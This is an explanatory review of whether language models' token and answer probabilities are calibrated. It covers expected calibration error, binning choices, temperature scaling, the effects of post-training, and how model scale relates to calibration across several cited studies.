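# Are the probabilities of pretrained language models calibrated, and does scale improve them?

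## What it means for a language model's probabilities to be calibrated

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next, given the words so far. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of all the outcomes to which the model assigns a 70% probability, about 70% should occur, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain.

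Studies seem to disagree about how well language models pass this check and whether larger models do better. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use "calibration" to mean several different measurements, and because the error score depends on how they compute it.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, put the typical vocabulary in the hundreds of thousands. For each position in a text the model computes one raw score per token, known as a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

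P(token k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% has a probability of 36%.

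The scores come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model on a very large body of text to minimise its log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with no other training is called a base model.

Almost every model the public uses has been trained further after pretraining. Fine-tuning for a narrow task can replace the model's output altogether. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained two small pretrained models to label pairs of sentences, and the resulting probabilities cover a handful of labels instead of a vocabulary. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned to them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022),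 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, note that this kind of training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Findings about base models therefore may not hold for the assistants made from them.

### The definition, the diagram and the error score

Take the model's most likely option as its prediction, and the probability of that option as its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the standard reference, define perfect calibration as

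P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions it makes at 80% should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Calibration also depends on which collection is chosen, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on mathematics.

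Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since the model is right less often than its probabilities imply, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few predictions.

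The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90%, of which 48 are right, and 40 predictions at 60%, of which 26 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 80%, a gap of 10 percentage points. In the second it is 65%, a gap of 5. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the score ignores the direction.

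Using this score, Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers tended to be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9 points, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5. Among networks that differed only in depth or width, ECE grew substantially with size. The researchers' explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, and can then lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. If this pattern held generally, very large language models would be badly calibrated.

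### Calibration is not knowledge

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a model can be fully calibrated and still miss information. Full calibration is stricter than the definition above because it covers the probabilities of all tokens, not only the top one. Their example is a model that ignores its context and gives every token its overall frequency in the language. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the model gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position, and "the" does come next in 5% of those positions. The same holds for every other token, so the model is fully calibrated. It is also nearly useless, because it makes the same prediction after "once upon a" as after "the Treaty of".

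The mathematics keeps the two qualities apart. Write X for the context, Y for the next token and q for the model's prediction. The average log loss then splits into three parts:

log loss = H(Y | X) + I(Y ; X | q) + calibration error

The first term is the unpredictability that remains in the text even for a perfect predictor. The second is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction. The third is the average divergence between the model's probabilities and the frequencies with which tokens occur when it predicts those probabilities. For the token-frequency model, the third term is zero and the second is very large. Pretraining reduces the sum of the second and third terms, which is one reason to expect decent calibration from base models. But when a larger model has a lower log loss, the whole improvement may come from the second term, so a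 lower loss is not by itself evidence of better calibration.

ECE has the same limitation. The model in the worked example was right 74 times out of 100, so its ECE would have been zero if it had attached 74% to every prediction. Its ECE would also have been zero with 80% on the first group and 65% on the second, which is more helpful to a user. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is better (lower) for these separate confidences, at 0.187, than for the flat 74%, at 0.192.

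### Temperature scaling, and what post-training does

The simplest way to correct miscalibration is to divide all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With two options at 90% and 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75% and 25%. As T grows, the options approach equal probability, and as T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that minimises log loss on examples set aside for this purpose.

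Temperature scaling works surprisingly well for a method that adjusts only one number. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 and beat more flexible methods on most of their image datasets. But a single temperature can't lower some confidences and raise others, so it can't fully correct the model in the worked example, which needs lower confidence at 90% and higher confidence at 60%.

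A fitted temperature well above 1 also shows that the model was overconfident. The temperatures for Desai and Durrett's classifiers were between 0.99 and 1.39 on data like their training data, and up to 3.61 on unfamiliar data. Kadavath and colleagues tried a single temperature of 2.5 on their RLHF model, which largely fixed what had looked like very poor calibration on three tests. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can fix.

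More recent models show the same split between base and post-trained versions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECE for both versions of three models with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, post-training raised ECE from 2.1 to 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.1 to 12.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 5.3 to 16.6 for Ministral-3-8B. But base models are not always well calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the base Ministral had an ECE of 13.5 points, not far below the 16.9 of its post-trained version.

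Comparable figures for leading commercial models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include them.

### Next tokens, given answers and meanings

There are at least three ways to define a correct prediction for a language model, although the discussion so far has assumed that the definition is clear. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these three.

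When a model predicts the next token of an existing text, a token counts as correct if it is the one the writer used, whether or not the resulting statement is true. If half of all texts on a subject repeat a myth, a model with perfect next-token calibration will give the myth a probability of one half, which correctly predicts how often the texts repeat it.

Multiple-choice questions change the standard, because an answer key decides what is correct. If the prompt lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and (D), one token stands for a whole answer, so the model's next-token probabilities are also probabilities over answers. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise, probability is split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang,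 Araki and colleagues (2020) found a question on which the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94.

A model answering in free text can word the same answer in different ways. When asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token probability measures its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They call the calibration of this confidence semantic calibration.

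A model can also write out its confidence as a percentage, as in "I am 80% sure". This verbal confidence is separate from the model's token probabilities, and either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

### Why ECE figures from different studies do not compare

There is no agreed way to compute ECE, even for the same object. The result depends on the number of bins because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes. If all 100 predictions in the worked example go into one bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, so the ECE drops from 8 points to 4. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) discusses this trade-off.

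Changing the number of bins usually has a milder effect on real data. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one set of predictions has an ECE of 13.3 points with 5 bins of equal width, 14.3 with 10, 14.9 with 15 and 15.6 with 20. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for the verbal confidence of GPT-5.2, which clusters on a few round values such as 95 and 100. Some researchers put the same number of predictions in each bin, so that most of a confident model's predictions don't fall into the top one or two.

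The choice of which probabilities to include matters more. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, always giving 70% to its top option and 10% to each of the others, and the top option is right 60% of the time. If we count only the top option, the ECE is 10 points. If we count all four options, a quarter of the predictions are off by 10 points and the other three quarters, which are right 13.3% of the time on average, are off by 3.3 points, so the ECE is 5 points.

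When a model chooses from a whole vocabulary instead of four options, nearly all its probabilities are tiny, and they can dominate the calibration score. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes treating each one as an independent prediction as incorrect and uninformative. Computing a separate error for each token also fails, because many tokens appear too rarely. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Their measure pools all tokens into shared bins and counts the gap per position in the text rather than per probability.

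| Study | What the model predicts | Probabilities counted | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | class of an image or document | top class | 15, equal width |
| Desai and Durrett | label or continuation | top option | 10, equal size |
| Jiang and colleagues | answer from a candidate list | all candidates | equal width |
| Kadavath and colleagues | lettered option | top option | 10, equal count |
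| Liu and colleagues | next token | whole vocabulary | 10, equal width |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | next token | top token | 15, equal width |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | meaning of an answer | most common meaning | none (smoothed estimate) |

ECE values are also easy to misread because papers use different units. Jiang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.095, which is 9.5 percentage points, while Desai and Durrett report 2.54, which is already in percentage points.

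Choices like these can reverse a ranking. Nixon and colleagues tested two versions of a method for correcting calibration on ImageNet, a large image collection. By ordinary ECE, the version that treats each class separately raised the error from 6.7 points to 8.3, while the plain version cut it to 1.5. When they computed the error class by class, the version that treats classes separately had the lower error, at 15.6 points against 18.1. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, where only the bins changed, three sets of confidence scores kept their order under all five binning rules. For the question of scale, the informative comparisons are those in which one study applies the same rule to models of several sizes.

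## Next-token probabilities on ordinary text

Base models are close to calibrated on human-written text. In the most direct test so far, the probability they gave to the most likely next token differed from how often that token was correct by less than two percentage points on average. Theory gives a good reason to expect this, although one step in the argument is an assumption.

### Why pretraining should produce calibration

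Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top token at many positions in a text, but that token comes next at only 60% of them. If we count each prediction as simply right or wrong, the average log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). With 60% confidence, the loss would be 0.673 nats, so overconfidence adds about 0.023 nats per prediction. We can remove this excess loss by replacing 70% with 60% wherever it occurs and sharing the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

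In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a theorem about yes-or-no predictions. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its log loss can't be lowered by a rule that changes predictions based only on their values, such as "replace 70% with 60%". When a calibrated model predicts 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the prediction equals this frequency, so no such rule can lower it. If the model is not calibrated, replacing each prediction with the outcome's actual frequency for that prediction lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a counterpart for language models.

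This condition is called local loss optimality, and it is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. Even the token-frequency model described earlier satisfies it, since no rule that uses only the model's predictions can improve them.

The theorem doesn't show that pretrained models meet the condition. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on an informal assumption that pretraining has already made any correction that would lower the loss and that the model could easily learn. This is plausible because a few extra layers are enough to carry out a rule like "turn 70% into 60%", and training optimizes for such reductions in loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about a cruder measure. It takes all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares their total probability under the model with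 their share of the training distribution. If the two differ, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached even a local minimum. Passing this check means less than having a low ECE, and even a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes it.

The assumption can fail for logistic regression, a simple method that also minimises log loss and whose predictions follow an S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues tried it on two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The right prediction is 50% everywhere between −1 and 1, but the best S-curve rises steadily through this range. Logistic regression is therefore badly calibrated even at its lowest possible loss, because an S-curve can't take the shape needed to correct its predictions.

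Calibration can also fail when a model overfits, as Guo and colleagues' larger image classifiers did. Training removes easy ways to lower the loss on the training data, but calibration requires that none remain on new data. Language models train on so much text that their loss on training text is close to their loss on new text, and developers monitor the loss on new text closely. The theory therefore suggests that size alone should not harm a language model's calibration, but it doesn't predict that size will help.

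### A test on recent web pages

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested base models on 96 English web texts from August 2026, chosen because the models were unlikely to have trained on such recent texts. Each model read the first 64 tokens of a text and then predicted the following tokens one by one, up to 960 per text. This gave 92,160 predictions for each Pythia model and 89,485 for each of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Pythia models are research models that were all trained on the same amount of text.

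The ECE of the top token was between 0.44 and 1.64 points for the ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and between 0.57 and 1.33 points for the seven Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion). Guo and colleagues' 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5 points.

The researchers also tested directly whether simple corrections could improve the predictions of 45 models from the open Pythia, Qwen, DataDecide and Delphi families. The corrections used only a model's probabilities as input, not the text. If a correction lowers the log loss on texts not used to fit it, the model was miscalibrated. The simplest correction adjusted the top token's probability with two fitted numbers and rescaled the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. The others were a single temperature, a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, and a small neural network that took all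 the probabilities as input.

None of these corrections lowered any model's log loss by as much as 0.34%, and the two-number correction never lowered it by more than 0.044%. But a model can have a sizeable calibration error even if correcting it barely lowers log loss, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Predicting 70% when the true probability is 69% adds only 0.00024 nats per prediction, about a hundredth of what a 10-point gap adds. Pythia-12B's log loss on these texts is about 2.3 nats per token, so even if every one of its predictions had the 10-point gap from the example above, removing it would lower the loss by only about 1%.

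The gains are also only a lower bound on the error:

gain = calibration error − calibration error that the correction leaves behind

The last term can't be negative, so the calibration error is at least as large as the gain, but it may be much larger if the correction is poor. This happened with Pythia-31M, where Ravanbakhsh and colleagues first tried a larger neural network as the correction. It made the loss on new text far worse, so their selection procedure left the predictions unchanged and the measured gain was zero. A smaller, more constrained network later produced a gain on the same texts. Since the model was the same both times, the zero gain reflected a poor correction rather than good calibration.

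### Larger models are not steadily better

In Qwen2.5, ECE fell by 0.76 points between the 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, with a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.95. Nearly all of that drop, 0.69 points, came between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The further drop of 0.07 points from 14 to 72 billion could be chance, since its range runs from a drop of 0.29 to a rise of 0.16. In the newer Qwen3 family, the drop of 0.25 points from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could also be chance.

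How much miscalibration is measured in Pythia depends on the correction used. The table shows how much each correction reduces log loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A larger reduction means that the correction detected more miscalibration.

| Pythia model | Two numbers | Temperature | Scale and offset per token | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.23 | 0.00 | 2.19 | 1.98 |
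| 31M | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.14 | 1.56 |
| 70M | 0.11 | −0.01 | 3.61 | 1.83 |
| 160M | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.75 | 1.69 |
| 410M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1.4B | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 2.8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 12B | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The largest Pythia model is the worst calibrated when judged by the two-number correction alone, and its gain is the highest of all 45 models. The small network instead shows calibration improving a great deal up to 2.8 billion parameters and then getting slightly worse. The ranges for the 2.8-billion and 12-billion models overlap, so this slight worsening may not be real.

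These results are compatible, because the two-number correction can only fix errors in the top token's probability. For the smallest model, it gains about a ninth as much as the network does, so most of the error the network detected was probably among the less likely tokens. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it gains more than half as much, probably because larger Pythia models have much smaller errors among the less likely tokens but a slightly larger error in the top token's probability.

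In other families, calibration appears to improve more with scale. In Delphi, the network's gain fell from 2.12 at 447 million parameters to 0.41 at 9.7 billion, although the larger Delphi models also had more training data. The clearest evidence comes from very small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained. These predict one of 256 byte values instead of a token from a large vocabulary, which makes it much easier to fit a correction to the whole distribution. At the largest training budget for each size, the network's average gain fell from 7.2 with 0.8 million parameters to 0.05 with 170 million. So scale clearly improves calibration among small models, but there is no good evidence that it still does above roughly ten billion parameters.

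### Errors below the top token

Top-token ECE measures calibration only for the token the model considers most likely, so it misses errors in the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, but they actually occur 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. Its top-token ECE is zero, although the other two probabilities are each off by 30 percentage points. These errors affect the text the model generates, because half of the tokens sampled from this distribution will be one of those two.

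Liu and colleagues designed Full-ECE to cover the whole distribution. They treat a token drawn at random from the model's probabilities as its prediction, and call the model fully calibrated if tokens drawn at probability q turn out to be the real next token a fraction q of the time. (This pools all tokens together, so it is a weaker condition than the full calibration that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define.) To compute the score, put every probability at every position into a bin. The sum of the probabilities in a bin is the number of times the real next token should have come from that bin, so

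Full-ECE = (1/N) × Σ_b | actual count(b) − expected count(b) |

where N is the number of positions. For example, if the probabilities between 0 and 10% add up to 200 over 1,000 positions, but the real token had a probability in that range 230 times, this bin adds 3 points.

Full-ECE is fairly stable when the number of bins changes. When Liu and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, Full-ECE had a relative standard deviation of about 8%, compared with more than 40% for a score that treats each token separately. Full-ECE also fell steadily during the pretraining of Baichuan-2 7B. This suggests that training improves calibration across the whole vocabulary, but the result covers only one model size, so it isn't evidence about scale.

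Full-ECE can still miss errors. If a model gives one rare token too much probability and another too little, the errors cancel when both fall into the same bin. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be calibrated in the strictest sense, which requires the entire list of probabilities to match the frequencies, because there are too many possible corrections of that kind for a model to learn them all. All these scores use human text, but Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that when a model writes at length, its uncertainty rises above its log loss on human text.

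### When the prompt fixes the odds

Some prompts imply exact probabilities for the next word. If a prompt describes a random draw from a bag of 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, the model should give "red" a probability of about 15%. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on many prompts like this and found large errors. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct value is about 50%.

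GPT-4o and the other models behind the paper's main results are post-trained. The researchers explicitly asked these models for calibrated probabilities, but they still did worse on the marble prompts and similar word problems than a rule that always gives 70% to the larger group. They mostly put too much probability on one option, and irrelevant details affected which one. When a prompt listed 51 purple items and then 98 white ones, GPT-4o mini gave purple a probability of 99.8% instead of 34%.

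The evidence against base models is weaker. Lovering and colleagues tested eight base models, which gave the two colours a combined 30% to 54% of their probability on the marble prompts. The rest went to other continuations of the sentence, and the paper's measure counts it as error. With 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a model that split 40% of its probability between the colours in exactly the right ratio would have an error of 0.44. The base models averaged 0.47 to 0.60 over all the marble prompts, so much of their apparent miscalibration may come from the wording of the task.

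Asking for a random whole number from a short range is a fairer test of base models, because they assigned 82% to 96% of their probability to valid answers. They gave the most likely number an average probability of 28%, above the ideal of 23%. After post-training, the average was 66%, so post-training seems responsible for much of the failure.

Model size had no consistent effect on the error. From the 9-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 2, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.47 on marble prompts but rose from 0.48 to 0.50 on word problems. The larger model gave more of its probability to the two colours, which lowers the marble error even if the odds between those colours are no more accurate.

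The odds in the bag also may not be the right standard for next-token calibration. A writer who mentions 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones may well have someone draw a red one, because it makes a better story. A model could therefore give red a higher probability than the 15% chance of drawing it from the bag and still be calibrated on the text.

Still, a model can be badly miscalibrated on one kind of prompt and look well calibrated on average. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 70%, including ten on marble prompts, where it is right only half the time. If it is right 70.2% of the time on the other 990, it gets 700 correct in total and the ECE is zero. The 0.2-point error on the other prompts cancels the 20-point error on the marble prompts. Even without this cancellation, the marble prompts would add only 0.2 points to the ECE.

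Pretraining also gives little weight to calibration errors on rare kinds of text. Correcting that 20-point error would reduce the loss by about 0.09 nats per marble prediction, but if such prompts account for one token in a million, the average loss barely changes. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated within each group that is easy to recognise and makes up a reasonable share of the training text. Calibration within many groups at once is called multicalibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested only long English prose from the web, so their low ECE doesn't guarantee good calibration on rarer kinds of text, such as exam questions with lettered answers.

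## Choosing among given answers

Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options are lettered and the model only has to pick a letter. Most studies from 2020 to 2022 that compared model sizes found that larger models were better calibrated. However, these studies tested very different kinds of models, and the most recent comparison of base models found little further improvement with size.

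### Fine-tuned classifiers

Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, which are pretrained to fill in blanked-out words rather than predict the next word. They fine-tuned both on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), whether two sentences mean the same (paraphrase), and which of four continuations of a scene is most plausible. Each model then answered new questions from the dataset it had trained on (in-domain) and from a different dataset for the same task (out of domain). For comparison, the researchers trained two small networks, DA and ESIM, without language-model pretraining.

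| Model | Parameters | Inference: ECE in / out | Paraphrase: ECE in / out | Continuation: ECE in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4M | 1.0 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 9.8 | 6.0 / 40.4 |
| ESIM | 4M | 1.3 / 12.8 | 3.7 / 8.4 | 7.0 / 19.6 |
| BERT | 110M | 2.5 / 7.0 | 2.7 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 110M | 1.9 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 11.9 |

The pretrained models were well calibrated in-domain, with an ECE of 1.8 to 2.7 points, but considerably worse out of domain, at 3.6 to 12.6. They usually had a lower ECE than the small networks, but both small networks had a lower ECE on in-domain inference, and ESIM's was slightly lower on out-of-domain paraphrases, which came from Twitter.

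A single temperature brought the in-domain errors down to between 0.8 and 1.1 points. It helped much less on the out-of-domain continuations, where BERT's ECE rose from 12.6 to 12.8. Label smoothing worked better there. It trains the model to give the correct label 90% instead of 100% and to split the remaining 10% among the other labels, so near-certainty is no longer rewarded. The lower confidence helps when the questions are harder than the training data but hurts otherwise. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.9 to 2.1 points on the out-of-domain continuations but rose from 1.8 to 8.8 on the in-domain ones.

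These results don't show how size affects calibration, because Desai and Durrett list BERT and RoBERTa at the same 110 million parameters. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a smaller version (109 to 140 million parameters) and a larger one (335 to 350 million) of five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The larger versions were slightly worse calibrated in-domain, except on the continuation task, and better calibrated out of domain. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, had already found that larger models were better calibrated out of domain.

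Later papers sometimes cite Desai and Durrett for a broader claim. For example, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites them as evidence that plain language models make well-calibrated predictions. But Desai and Durrett tested models that had been fine-tuned to predict a few labels instead of words, so we can't tell from their result whether next-token probabilities are calibrated.

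### Scoring the written-out answer

Jiang and colleagues tested models that answer in words. Their prompts listed the options with letters, but they scored the text of each answer rather than its letter. They multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens and divided the product by the total for all the candidates:

confidence(answer) = P(answer | question) / Σ P(candidate | question)

Suppose the four options have probabilities of 3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Dividing each by their total of 5% gives confidences of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. This calculation ignores the other 95% of the model's probability, which went to text that isn't one of the options.

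The main models were T5, which learns to restore missing pieces of web text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on question answering. The harder test set consisted of the exam questions now known as MMLU.

| Model | Standard sets: accuracy | Standard sets: ECE | Harder set: accuracy | Harder set: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3B | 31.3% | 23.1 | 26.8% | 24.8 |
| T5, 11B | 35.9% | 20.6 | 27.4% | 23.5 |
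| UnifiedQA, 3B | 76.9% | 9.5 | 43.7% | 22.2 |
| UnifiedQA, 11B | 81.6% | 6.7 | 47.9% | 17.5 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that these models are not well calibrated. T5's poor result is not very surprising, since nobody had trained it to answer questions. But GPT-2 large, an ordinary next-token model with 0.7 billion parameters, did no better, with an ECE of 24.4 points at 27% accuracy. The same fine-tuning as UnifiedQA raised its accuracy to 41% but left its ECE almost unchanged at 24.3 points.

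The 11-billion-parameter models had a lower ECE in every case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the pattern differs from Guo and colleagues' image classifiers because language models have far more training data, so a larger one can use its extra capacity to model text and store facts. The lower ECE could also result from higher accuracy alone. Most of UnifiedQA's confidences were close to 0 or 100%, and if an overconfident model's confidence doesn't change, any rise in accuracy lowers its ECE. Accuracy rose by four to five points, so these results don't show that the larger model is better at estimating its own uncertainty.

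Wording also affects the scores. On one question, "devoted" scored 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" scored 0.94. (These can't be plain probabilities of whole answers, because with two other wordings they add up to 1.48.) The researchers added up the scores of several paraphrases of each option. In a version of UnifiedQA that they had trained further to compare candidates, this lowered ECE on the harder set from 14.4 points to 12.2. Temperature scaling lowered it to 7.5, so overconfidence seems to have been a bigger problem than wording.

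### Lettered options

In 2022 a large collaboration released BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks for language models, and analysed the calibration of many models on it. According to a summary by Kadavath and colleagues, calibration improved with model size.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, along with MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logic). The prompt listed lettered options, and they took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that answer.

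Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest model was close to calibrated even on LogiQA, which is hard for language models. Putting five solved examples before the question improved calibration further. The results appear in charts rather than tables, so it is hard to say by how many points each increase in size improved calibration.

Accuracy also rose with size, so, as with UnifiedQA, the lower calibration error might only reflect higher accuracy. There is some evidence against this, because Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks. If higher accuracy alone lowered the calibration error, the models should have been best calibrated on the tasks where they were most accurate.

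Good calibration depended on the question's format. The same models were worse calibrated in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. They were also much worse calibrated when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help.

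Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can normally succeed by comparing the options with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is right. This can't fully explain the problem, because the largest model was well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. The phrase "none of the above" may also contribute.

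### How much does the format explain?

Answer format could explain much of why Jiang and colleagues found poor calibration and Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to Mary Shelley being the author of *Frankenstein*, split equally between "Mary Shelley", "Shelley" and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", and 30% to "Bram Stoker", in that wording only. If the options are "Mary Shelley" and "Bram Stoker", scoring the text of each gives 20% and 30%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these make the model appear 60% confident in the wrong author. If the options are lettered, all three wordings correspond to the same letter, so the model can give Shelley 67%.

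The best evidence for this explanation is that Kadavath and colleagues' models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the answer. BIG-bench's default format also shows the options, so hiding them isn't the cause. The way each team computed ECE doesn't explain the contrast either, because Kadavath and colleagues counted only the top answer, which they note gives a larger error, while Jiang and colleagues averaged over all the candidates.

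But the studies can't show how much of the gap is due to format, because too much else differs. Jiang and colleagues' models were smaller and had mostly been trained to fill in missing text rather than predict the next token. UnifiedQA had also been fine-tuned. Most of the questions were different too, and paraphrases helped UnifiedQA only modestly. Scoring UnifiedQA on the answer letters would be a simple test of the effect of format, but Jiang and colleagues scored only the written answers.

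### Before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU. The base model's probabilities for the letters A to D generally matched how often those answers were correct, with an ECE of 0.7 percentage points. Post-training raised the ECE to 7.4 points. The comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether scale improves calibration.

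*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The researchers suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in more than scale, and these figures cover only their most confident answers.

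Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF model, but later work has only partly confirmed this. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, which lowered the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 points to 9.8, still a sizeable error. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a single temperature improved the calibration of some post-trained models but worsened that of Llama 3.1.

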